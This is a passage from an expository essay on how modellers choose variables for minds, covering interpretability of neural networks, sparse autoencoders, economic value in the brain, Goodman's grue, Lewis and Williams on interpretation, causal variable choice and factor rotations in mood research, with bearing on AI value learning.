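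One remedy is to allow only rotations of the activity. In the mango task, the score for a rotation rose roughly in step with the larger network's own ability, as it should in a good test. But this restriction makes the structural assumption that networks store variables along straight lines, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and they recommend deciding case by case.

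Another remedy is to require the map to work in new circumstances. A flexible map did badly when Sutter's team tested it on sentences with names absent from its training. This is encouraging, and Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation is the most useful way to approach these questions. But the flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the researcher must again decide how far a map has to generalise.

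Rotations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with a spare unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. Another direction in the model's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the spare unit is at −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the verb direction is at −0.5 for both, where any value below zero gives "is". A researcher tests a "feature" that lies halfway between the two directions. Copying its value from the sentence about a woman into the sentence about a man raises both quantities by 1. The verb direction moves to +0.5 and the model writes "are", so gender seems to control the verb, although the spare unit normally has no effect on verbs.

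The paper reports features of this kind in trained models on grammar and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A researcher could make the same mistake with a brain. If one pattern of activity differs between nights with and without intruders, and an unrelated pattern makes the guard run, the researcher could combine the two and call the result the guard's belief about intruders.

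### Extracting variables without a hypothesis

In all these tests, somebody has to propose the variables first. A sparse autoencoder is a program that automatically extracts candidate variables from a network's activity. It learns a dictionary of features and tries to reconstruct the activity at any moment from only a few of them. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true units.

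*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Larger dictionaries contained some information that smaller ones missed, and adding the entries with that information to a smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction.

But the larger dictionaries weren't better in every way, because many of their entries were compounds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can give every combination its own entry and use only one for a blue square. Since training rewards using few entries, it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

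To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, another language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries, and the study covers just two language models. Still, the researchers found no dictionary size at which the features were both complete and indivisible, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. A dictionary for Clara's brain might contain "likes café B", or it might contain "likes strong coffee" and "likes a morning walk". The two dictionaries would lead to different predictions about what she would do if B moved next door.

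### Does the brain contain value?

The best-studied candidate for a preference variable in the brain is economic value, a single scale on which an animal compares different goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from a brain region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. To take an invented ratio, if a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer, measured in these units. The activity of others varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, or with which juice it chose.

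The activity of these neurons did not depend on where the offers appeared or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose, so they were not representing the value of an action. Slow drift is also less of a worry here than for the action-value neurons, because the offers varied from one trial to the next.

These were still correlations. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric currents through the same region. Strong currents made the monkeys' choices more erratic. Weak currents shifted their choices towards the juice offered in the wider range of amounts, as expected if the neurons represent value. Neurons there adjust to the range on offer, so the same extra firing represents more value when the range is wide. This is much better evidence than a finding that damage to the region disrupts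 choice, because the hypothesis predicted which juice would benefit.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, doubt that the brain normally uses a common scale of value. Like the simulated learner that had no action values, an animal can learn what to do without storing what anything is worth. People can also choose by rules of thumb, such as taking the familiar brand. Researchers estimate value from choices, so neural activity involved in attention or in planning a choice may correlate with those estimates without representing value. Hayden and Niv allow that someone might work out a value when a task calls for it.

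The two accounts predict different results for new choices. On a common scale, if one drop of grape juice is worth three of apple and one of apple is worth two of water, then one of grape should be worth about six of water. Stimulation that raises the value of grape should make the animal choose it more often over both apple and water. If animals instead learn policies or use rules of thumb, the ratios may not multiply in this way, and stimulation that shifts choices from apple to grape might not affect choices between grape and water. The stimulation results favour a common scale for monkeys trained to choose between juices. They are weaker evidence about a person choosing between two careers, who has had no such training and may never have compared the two before.

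Some proposals in AI alignment depend on whether the brain has a value function, meaning estimates of future reward. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), for example, defines human values as mental representations that encode this function. If Hayden and Niv are right, there may be no such function to encode.

Brain research can show that wanting and liking are separate variables, but it can't show which of them a helper should serve. Sotala cites evidence that the two depend on different neural processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it before tasting it in that state. Sotala ties human values mainly to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

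### Ku's definition

June Ku's *MetaEthical.AI* (2019) is an unusually explicit attempt to state when a brain has a particular set of beliefs and preferences. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain. An AI system searches through possible decision algorithms, each with its own degrees of belief and strengths of preference, and selects one by three criteria. The brain has to implement the algorithm, in roughly Chalmers's sense. The algorithm should compress the person's behaviour into a short description. It should also be charitable, attributing as much rationality to the person as the other criteria allow.

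Requiring that the brain implement a model's algorithm can rule out models that behaviour alone can't. From Clara's choices, her modeller couldn't tell whether she preferred café B or falsely believed that A was closed. But suppose that seeing lowered shutters put part of her brain into a certain state, and that changing that state would send her to A the next morning. That state would then correspond to the false belief in one algorithm, while an algorithm with only a preference for B would wrongly predict that she would still go to B.

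The implementation requirement does less to exclude the strange accounts of Felix's eating and sleeping. His brain implements the indifferent planner if some part of it stores the rewards without affecting what he does, and any inert piece of tissue will serve. If his brain does have a working store of rewards, an investigator can still reverse the sign of his preferences by swapping the labels "high" and "low" on its states, without changing the brain. Compression doesn't help much, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these accounts are about as short as any. Only charity clearly rules them out, because a person whose preferences have no effect, or the opposite of the normal effect, is completely irrational. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and no brain scan could confirm it.

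Ku also has to explain how a state inside the head can be about something outside it. In this proposal, the simplest mental states refer to the person's own sensations, and others refer to the world through descriptions such as "whatever is causing this sensation". If the guard's brain treats the figure he sees as the effect of something behind the glass, his preference can be about x, and painting over the glass won't satisfy it. But two thermostats can be alike inside, with the same metal spring, when one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner. When the spring closes the switch, one warms the room and the other cools it. An investigator who wants to know what either thermostat is for has to check what it is connected to outside.

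Charity can also go too far, since the greedy account of Felix, on which he always wants exactly what he does, makes him perfectly rational. Implementation ought to exclude this account, because his brain would have to store rewards for particular actions, and changing a stored reward would have to change what he did. But if Hayden and Niv are right, much of the brain may work much like that. It would hold learned tendencies for each situation, and the person would act on the strongest. An investigator could label those tendencies "rewards", and the account would meet all three criteria. A man who bites his nails out of habit, and has spent years trying to stop, would then count as someone who wants to bite his nails.

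## What makes one variable natural and another gerrymandered?

Ku's search covers every possible decision algorithm, so some candidates will have very strange preferences. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what is wrong with strange categories. His example was "grue", which describes anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But an emerald first examined after that date will look green if it is green and blue if it is grue.

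Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes grue seem gerrymandered. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would instead need the date to define "green". To them, "green" means grue if someone examines the thing before the date and bleen otherwise, so green is the category that seems gerrymandered.

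Preferences can have the same form. Ruth drinks tea nearly every afternoon. One modeller says that she prefers tea, and another says that she prefers "teafee", which is tea until 2030 and coffee from then on. If both think she takes her preferred drink with probability 0.95, they assign the same probability to anything she does before 2030, so her choices before then can't favour either account. As with planners and rewards, which account is simpler depends on the language used to state it. Someone who grew up with the words "teafee" and "coftea" (coffee until 2030 and tea from then on) would say that Ruth had changed her mind if she kept drinking tea in 2030.

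One reply to Goodman is that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would still have been green, and so not grue. Warren (2021) points out that a defender of grue can assert the reverse, that the emerald would have been grue and not green. Only one of these claims can be right, but examining emeralds can't settle which, because both are about what an emerald would have been like if nobody had examined it.

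Ruth's case is slightly better, because a modeller can intervene on her beliefs. If she has resolved to switch to coffee when she retires at the end of 2029, a convincing newspaper dated 2031 should make her ask for coffee now. Some real preferences do follow the calendar in this way. A man who refuses to drive on the Sabbath will also refuse on a Tuesday if he thinks it is Saturday. His preference looks gerrymandered if the modeller lists only days and car journeys, but he is following a single rule. If Ruth sees the newspaper and still asks for tea, she probably has no such resolution. Her taste could still change when 2030 arrives, whatever she believes about the date, and no experiment before then can rule that out.

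Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, since people have made many predictions with it and hardly any with "grue". This describes which categories people rely on, but it gives a modeller who doesn't already share their habits no reason to adopt those categories.

### What a reasonable person could want

The philosopher David Lewis asked in "Radical Interpretation" (1974) how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis required that the beliefs and desires attributed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does, and that they be the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis explained why the first requirement is too weak on its own.

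Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth posts money to a sister abroad and never hears back. On the ordinary account, she thinks her sister will eat well with probability 0.9 if she posts the money and 0.2 if she doesn't. She values her sister's eating well at 10 and her going hungry at 0, so posting is worth 9 to her and not posting is worth 2. On a twisted account, she thinks her sister will go hungry with probability 0.9 if she posts the money and 0.2 if she doesn't, and she values her sister's going hungry at 10 and her eating well at 0. Posting is again worth 9 to her and not posting is worth 2.

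New evidence needn't separate the two accounts. Both accounts imply that Ruth would stop posting money if she learned that thieves were emptying the envelopes, because the money could no longer make a difference. Lewis's argument applies to any sensible set of beliefs and desires. If one swaps possible worlds that are alike in the person's evidence and behaviour, and makes the same swap in both the probabilities and the values, the resulting odd beliefs and odd desires cancel out.

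This account is harder to rule out than the sign-reversed account of the shy woman, who planned against her own wishes, because the twisted Ruth plans perfectly. If Ku's requirement of charity is only that people choose good means to their ends, it can't exclude her. The objections to the twisted account are that anyone with Ruth's experience of money and food would be unreasonable to believe that money causes hunger, and that it is strange to want a sister to starve. Naturalness doesn't help rule the account out, since "hungry" and "well fed" are equally ordinary properties.

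Lewis appealed to naturalness to handle cases like teafee. He thought that an interpreter should presume that people's beliefs and desires concern fairly natural properties, unless there is strong reason to think otherwise. Someone may want a long life, for example, but she is unlikely to want a long life if she wasn't born on a Monday and a life of an even number of weeks if she was. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in those terms. Physics has no word for tea, but teafee would take longer to define, because its definition would have to cover tea, coffee and a date. Tea is therefore more natural than teafee, provided that the vocabulary of physics isn't itself gerrymandered. Lewis believed that one vocabulary is objectively right, but no measurement could show this to someone who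 doubted it, because they would describe the result in their own terms.

Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), puts more weight on reasonableness. He holds that the correct interpretation is the one on which the person responds best to their reasons, given their experiences, and he expects this to explain much of the preference for natural contents. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds has good reason to expect another green one, so an interpreter should take them to be thinking about green. The approach also handles Ruth well, because the taste of tea is a reason to want it, while a date is a reason to want something only if it is connected to something she cares about, such as her retirement.

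Williams therefore needs facts about what is reasonable instead of a measure of the length of definitions in physics, but a lifelong user of "grue" would dispute those facts too. For a modeller, reasonableness is thus a normative assumption, and it can be wrong about a particular person. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. If somebody chose like this for years, a modeller should believe the evidence, as Lewis's presumption allows.

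### Translated causes

People who build causal models have tried to state standards that don't depend on anyone's view of what is reasonable. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows why this is difficult. Imagine many pairs of particles at rest on a line. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, vary independently from pair to pair, and neither affects the other. The same pairs also have the properties

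C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

Anyone who knows C and D can calculate P₁ and P₂, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C from 7 to 4 without changing D means moving the particles to 0 and 4.

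C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and nothing else affects both. The positions don't cause C and D, which just describe those positions at the same moment in another way. Standard methods for inferring causes assume that such correlations don't occur. If one of the original variables affects the other, the translation can also produce a loop, in which each new variable affects the other. When Spirtes wrote, no method could reliably handle both complications together. A 2012 method from the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt and his colleagues can do so for linear systems if researchers perform enough experiments (listed in Caltech's *causal & statistical inference*). So a bad choice of variables makes causes harder, but not always impossible, to find.

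For the particles, we can choose between the two sets of variables because the particles are in different places. Changing C without changing D means moving both particles at once, each by exactly the right amount, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to coordinate this reliably. Spirtes doesn't think this will help in psychology, because traits such as intelligence and authoritarianism don't occupy separate regions. Felix's hunger and tiredness don't either.

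In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the translation to linear models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He then considers whether a preference for simpler causal systems, or the possibility of intervening, could help choose between the descriptions.

A preference for simple systems can go too far. Suppose A is how hot Anna feels, B is how much she wants to take off her jumper, and B = 3A + e, where e covers everything else that affects this wish. A modeller could replace B with F = B − 3A, the part of the wish that heat doesn't explain. Then A and F have no causal connection, so the diagram has no arrows. This is the simplest possible diagram, but it leaves out the fact that feeling hot makes Anna want to take off her jumper, a fact that would help someone make her comfortable.

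Interventions are more promising. Let P₁ now be Felix's hunger and P₂ his tiredness, and suppose that someone can do four things to him:

| Action | Hunger | Tiredness | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give him a sandwich | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Let him nap | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Give him drug 1 | +2 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Give him drug 2 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +3 |

A carer who can offer sandwiches or a bed should use hunger and tiredness as the variables, because each action changes only one of them. A doctor who has only the two imaginary drugs should use C and D for the same reason.

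The carer might object that the first drug changes two things at once, but the doctor can say the same about the sandwich. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that such disputes can become circular. In their dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B and not the other way round, so she tells Omar that setting B to 5 will not change how A varies. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, which means she accepts his experiment as an intervention on B alone only if A behaves as she predicted.

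Under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations will pass every experiment. Jørgensen and his co-authors prove that several attractive requirements for matching actions to interventions can't all hold without this kind of circularity. Experiments can still refute a model if researchers restrict which actions count as which interventions, as experimental protocols and background knowledge often do implicitly. In Felix's case, this means deciding, before he eats the sandwich, what it is supposed to change.

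### Woodward's standards and cholesterol

The philosopher James Woodward, who explains causes in terms of interventions, has defended several standards for choosing variables. We should be able to change each variable separately from the others. The relations between variables should continue to hold when circumstances change. And no variable should overlap with another by definition. If one variable is "Ruth drinks tea" and another is "Ruth drinks something hot", the first logically implies the second, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the first were true and the second false.

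Total cholesterol fails the standard of clear intervention because it is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which patients whose diet keeps their total at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high total. This doesn't show what lowering the total does, because a medium total could consist of medium amounts of both or of a lot of LDL and very little HDL. Randomising the trial doesn't reveal the problem. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a reader who is confused by studies with opposite results about cholesterol until LDL and HDL are treated as separate variables.

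"Ruth likes tea" could be a mixture of the same kind, if she likes both the taste and the caffeine. Making her tea weaker and switching her to decaf would then both make tea less attractive to her, but they would differ in how they affect whether she falls asleep at her desk.

Dong argues that the choice depends on the effect under study. Total cholesterol might be a good variable for some other health outcome. He prefers to ask whether a particular study should use a variable as a cause, rather than whether the variable is a cause in general. The statistician Paul Holland was stricter, holding that only treatments can be causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle give to a subject or withhold. Attributes of the subject don't qualify, because one can't change them without changing other characteristics too. A taste for tea looks like an attribute, so Holland's rule would exclude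 much of what a human model is meant to represent.

Researchers can also derive variables from causal relations, as another paper on Caltech's list shows. A program received detailed measurements of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific, but no record of past climate events. By grouping patterns according to how wind and temperature were related, it picked out El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases. Grouping temperature patterns alone didn't find them, nor did grouping wind and temperature together without regard to their relationship. This is good evidence that some variables are natural by the standard of having a causal role, because the program recovered categories that climate scientists already used. But people had told it to relate wind to temperature, and a different pair of measurements might have produced different categories.

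*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that limits on measurements, data and modelling techniques can also justify a choice of variables, and calls these limits the "tyranny of availability". Such limits explain why so many models of people contain purchases and clicks, which are easy to count. A modeller who has only purchase records may be right to build a model around them, but that doesn't make a purchase a better guide to what Ruth wants than something nobody recorded.

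### Variables as information

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that a variable is nothing more than the information it contains. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he says that if X and X′ are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which one a third variable responds to.

In Garrabrant's framework, a variable is a way of dividing up a set of possibilities, much like a question about which possibility is the actual one. For example, there are 32 strings of five bits, and "what is the first bit?" divides them into two groups of 16. A factorisation is a set of such questions in which every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Asking for each of the five bits is a factorisation of the 32 strings. One can build other questions from these, such as whether the first two bits match. But, as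 with the two comparisons in Geiger's network, one could equally well start with the first bit and whether the first two match, and work out the second bit from those. Garrabrant describes a factorisation as a choice of which variables are primitive.

When he applies the framework to statistics, he mostly treats the factors as independent sources of randomness, and this can break the tie. Suppose Ruth is bored on 90% of afternoons, whether or not she is thirsty. "Thirsty" and "bored" are then independent. If "match" means she is both or neither, its probability is 0.9 when she is thirsty and 0.1 when she isn't, so "thirsty" and "match" are not independent, and the original pair is better. If she is bored on exactly half of her afternoons, the probability of a match is 0.5 either way, and the two pairs are equally good.

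Such ties are common in some kinds of model. Spirtes notes that in linear systems where all variables are normally distributed, infinitely many sets of variables pass a similar test of independence. For example, if P₁ and P₂ are independent and have equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent. Neuroscientists faced the same choice, between a pair of variables and their sum and difference, with action values.

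Suppose the guard writes his verdict in a notebook every night, so that his judgement and the notebook always agree. Many people will feel that it matters which of them makes him run, and that Garrabrant's view leaves this out. Garrabrant could answer that if someone can alter the notebook without altering the judgement, there is a possibility in which they differ, so they aren't copies. The disagreement is then about which possibilities to include. For example, a preference for tea and a preference for teafee divide Ruth's possible afternoons before 2030 in the same way, so on his view they are one variable unless the set also includes afternoons in the 2030s.

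*Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) takes a more moderate position. It counts two models with different variables as equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information that their shared variables can express. This is sensible when the shared variables include everything that matters. But if two models of Clara share only her situations and her actions, they could be equivalent by this standard even though one attributes her visits to café B to a preference and the other to habit.

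### Three candidates compared

Suppose a modeller needs one variable for whatever causes Ruth's choice of drink. The table compares a liking for tea, a liking for teafee, and the catch-all "whatever state makes her choose as she does".

| Standard | Tea | Teafee | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits her choices before 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes, perfectly |
| Short definition in English | Yes | No | Yes |
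| Short definition for someone raised on "teafee" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural content, for Lewis | Fairly | Less | No content to judge |
| Reasonable, for Williams | Yes | Only with a reason for the date | No content to judge |
| Separate from thirst, habit and beliefs | Yes, if it isn't a mixture | Yes, if it isn't a mixture | No |
| Stable relation to her choices | If she stays with tea | If she switches in 2030 | Always |
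| No overlap with her choices by definition | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Distinct information before 2030, for Garrabrant | Same as teafee | Same as tea | Different |

The catch-all does best on fit and stability but is useless. It has the same fault as Armstrong's "whatever makes the guard think there is an intruder". Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that standards based on interventions can also favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. The ban on overlapping definitions excludes this example, but a modeller could evade the ban by listing, without mentioning tea, every brain state that leads to it.

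The only standards that separate tea from teafee depend on a language, a view of what is reasonable, or what happens after 2030, so no neutral standard makes teafee the gerrymandered one today. A modeller should still strongly favour tea, because everything else they expect of the 2030s, such as kettles working, also relies on projecting ordinary categories into the future.

Naturalness is therefore relative, but what it is relative to depends on the standard. A definition is short relative to a language. A variable can be changed separately relative to a range of interventions, and the purpose of the model determines which interventions and outcomes matter. Someone who only has to stock Ruth's cupboard can treat her liking for tea as one variable, but someone who wants to offer her decaf needs to separate her liking for the taste from her liking for the caffeine. The choice of variables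 is still not entirely up to the modeller, because once a doctor has decided to study heart disease, biology determines whether total cholesterol is an adequate variable.

For a helper, the causal standards seem the best place to start, since the helper can list their possible actions and the results they care about. But these standards don't determine what the selected quantities are about. The two accounts of Ruth and her sister can use the same brain states, changed by the same events and leading to the same envelopes. They differ only in whether one state is a belief that money feeds people or that it starves them, and whether another is a wish for her sister to eat or to go hungry. To choose between these labels, the helper has to assume something about what a reasonable person would believe and want.

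## How do psychologists choose variables for mental states, and do the choices hold up?

Psychologists have long had to choose internal variables without an independent list of what a mind contains. They often start from questionnaires. Mood is one of the best-documented examples.

Suppose Anna and several hundred other people rate how excited, calm, tense and sad they feel at this moment. Those who feel excited seldom feel sad, and those who feel tense seldom feel calm. Factor analysis is a statistical method that accounts for such patterns with a few latent variables, called factors, each of which affects several ratings. With two factors F and G, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1, a person's rating of word i is

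ratingᵢ = aᵢF + bᵢG + eᵢ.

The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, called loadings, measure how strongly each factor affects the word's rating, and eᵢ covers whatever affects that word alone. If the ratings also have a variance of 1, the correlation between words i and j is aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ.

A psychologist might call the factors pleasantness and arousal and estimate the loadings in the first two columns of this table (the numbers are invented).

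| | Pleasantness | Arousal | Energy | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Calm | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Tense | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Sad | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |

The correlation between excited and sad is then −0.36 − 0.36 = −0.72. Calm and tense have the same correlation, and the other four pairs have none. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which means replacing the two factors with

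energy = (pleasantness + arousal)/√2 and tension = (arousal − pleasantness)/√2.

This gives the last two columns. The correlation between excited and sad is now −0.85 × 0.85, which is still −0.72, and all the other correlations also stay the same. Any other angle would give the same correlations, so we can't determine which pair of variables is right by collecting more questionnaires.

Psychologists traditionally choose the angle that gives "simple structure", where each word has a large loading on one factor and almost none on the other. Energy and tension fit this criterion best here, but only because of the words on the questionnaire. If the words had been "happy", "sad", "alert" and "sleepy", pleasantness and arousal would probably have fit best.

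### Two maps of mood

Psychologists have argued about this rotation for decades. James Russell describes moods by their pleasantness and arousal. In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen rotated his axes by 45 degrees to pass through the densest clusters of mood words, as the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* explains. They called the new variables Positive Affect and Negative Affect, which correspond to energy and tension in the table.

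The names "Positive Affect" and "Negative Affect" have misled many people. Watson and Tellegen's questionnaire measures Positive Affect with ten words, including "active", "alert" and "enthusiastic", but not "happy" or "serene". Its words for Negative Affect include "nervous" and "hostile" but not "sad". LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, complain that many researchers take the model to mean that pleasure and displeasure are independent. In the model, only the two rotated variables, Positive Affect and Negative Affect, are independent, and each mixes pleasantness with arousal.

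A helper that tries to raise Anna's Positive Affect could make the same mistake. It would have a reason to get her excited but none to help her feel calm, because calm has a loading of 0 on that variable. If it tried to raise pleasantness instead, it would have equal reason to do either. The two pairs of variables contain the same information and predict the same ratings, but anyone who tries to increase a single variable may aim for different feelings depending on which pair they use.

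Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, tried to settle what the questionnaires show. Part of the confusion came from measurement error. Some people tick high numbers for everything, which makes opposite feelings look less opposed than they are. In an earlier study by Green, Goldman and Salovey, ratings of happiness and sadness had a correlation of only −0.25. The correlation was −0.84 after the researchers used several response formats to estimate and remove the errors.

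In their largest study, of 316 people, Feldman Barrett and Russell used separate sets of words to measure pleasantness and arousal and the rotated axes, Positive Affect and Negative Affect. Pleasantness and arousal accounted for 81% of the variation in Positive Affect and 90% of the variation in Negative Affect. In the reverse analysis, Positive and Negative Affect accounted for 87% of the variation in pleasantness and 82% of the variation in arousal. The two pairs therefore contain nearly the same information, and Feldman Barrett and Russell wrote that researchers typically don't choose between such models on statistical grounds.

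The one difference was that pleasantness and arousal were nearly independent, with an estimated correlation of 0.13 that was not significant, while the rotated axes had a correlation of −0.46. *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect* (1999) explains such numbers by the angle between two moods on the circle. Independence requires 90 degrees, and in Feldman Barrett and Russell's data the rotated axes were about 115 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.42. If independence is the standard, this favours Russell's variables, but only slightly, because every axis on the map has another at 90 degrees to it. Someone could keep Watson and Tellegen's Positive Affect and choose slightly different words for its partner.

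Two variables may also be independent only on average. In five studies, people rated their energy and tension every three waking hours for up to two weeks. Overall, the two were almost unrelated, but they reliably rose and fell together in some people and moved in opposite directions in others. If Anna's energy and tension tend to rise together, and each varies by about the same amount, her pleasantness and arousal are the independent pair. So a modeller who wants independent variables for one person can't simply copy the ones that are independent in a population.

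### Looking outside the questionnaire

As with Felix's hunger and tiredness, an outside influence could help to break the tie if it changed one variable but not the other.

Time of day seems to influence Positive Affect but not Negative Affect. When 196 students rated their moods about seven times a day for a week, Positive Affect rose sharply from early morning until noon, stayed level on average until nine in the evening and then fell. Negative Affect had no significant daily rhythm. On the ideal map, Russell would have to describe the morning change as equal rises in pleasantness and arousal, which is less simple than a rise in one variable.

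However, the real axes are not at 45 degrees, which weakens the argument. According to Feldman Barrett and Russell's estimates, raising arousal by one standard deviation raises the Positive Affect axis by 0.62 and the Negative Affect axis by 0.30. Raising pleasantness by one standard deviation raises Positive Affect by 0.57 and lowers Negative Affect by 0.92. So if people wake up, become one standard deviation more aroused and feel a third of a standard deviation better, Positive Affect rises by about 0.8 and Negative Affect stays about the same. A rhythm mostly in arousal could therefore produce the observed pattern.

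Drug experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can assign drugs at random. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (Watson, Wiese and colleagues, 1999) connects the rotated variables to two biological systems, one for approaching rewards and one for withdrawing from threats. If this is right, a drug that acts on only one system should change only one of the variables.

The letter *Alteration of Personality by Serotonergic Intervention* discusses a trial in which Brian Knutson and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either a placebo or paroxetine, an antidepressant that increases the availability of serotonin, for four weeks. Paroxetine lowered Negative Affect and had no significant effect on Positive Affect. In Russell's terms, it made people feel better and less aroused. But the letter also mentions a study of a similar drug, fluoxetine, that found no significant psychological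 effects in 15 healthy volunteers, though a study that small could easily have missed one. And in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, an experiment with 64 healthy volunteers, drugs of this type strengthened positive biases in how people processed rewards. So serotonin doesn't appear to act only on negative feelings.

The claim that dopamine drives Positive Affect has a similar gap. Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, gave healthy people L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and neither of two doses changed their positive mood. Dopamine does influence whether people approach rewards, so the result fits the separation of wanting from liking in Sotala's account better than it fits either map of mood.

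Brain imaging has not settled the question either. *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2015) pooled 397 studies with 6,827 participants to compare three hypotheses: that pleasant and unpleasant feelings depend on one system whose activity rises or falls steadily from unpleasant to pleasant, that they depend on two separate systems, and that they both draw on a flexible set of regions that respond to feelings of either kind. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* summarises the results as clearly favouring the flexible set and giving little support to the other two. The regions included the amygdala and the ventral striatum, which people often associate with fear and reward respectively.

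*Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* reports a compatible result from a different method, which uses infrared light to measure blood flow near the brain's surface. A program was good at distinguishing emotional experiences from neutral ones but poor at telling positive from negative ones. *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization* found brain regions that are involved in both Positive and Negative Affect but have different connections for each.

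These findings count against the idea that each mood variable has its own large region. They are weaker evidence about smaller mechanisms, because a scanner averages over a huge number of neurons, so two groups of cells mixed together in one region would look like a single system. Arousal might also explain some of the shared activity, since strong feelings of both kinds tend to be arousing. The pooled analysis, which Feldman Barrett co-wrote, did not confirm the single scale of pleasantness that her map might suggest.

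### The same rotation in personality

Personality researchers have had a similar dispute. Hans Eysenck described people on two axes, extraversion and neuroticism. In 1970, Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating these axes to obtain anxiety, which is high in neurotic introverts, and impulsivity, which is high in neurotic extraverts. His reasons were biological. He thought anxious people were especially sensitive to punishment and impulsive people to reward, and he drew on experiments with sedatives and brain damage in animals.

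Gray's argument resembles Watson's, but the two don't obviously lead to the same variables. Meyer and Shack (1989) analysed mood and personality together in *Structural Convergence of Mood and Personality* and found that Positive Affect lined up with extraversion and Negative Affect with neuroticism. Watson's variables for approach and withdrawal therefore lie along Eysenck's axes, while Gray's for reward and punishment lie between them. Biology can be a good reason to prefer one angle for the axes, but here two rather similar biological theories lead to different angles.

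### One hidden cause or a network

Every rotation so far is based on the assumption that hidden factors cause the answers. A more basic disagreement is whether these factors exist. On the usual account of depression, an underlying condition causes insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, much as an infection causes a cough and a fever. On the network account, "depression" is a name for a whole set of symptoms and problems that cause one another. Insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and worry about unfinished work keeps the person awake.

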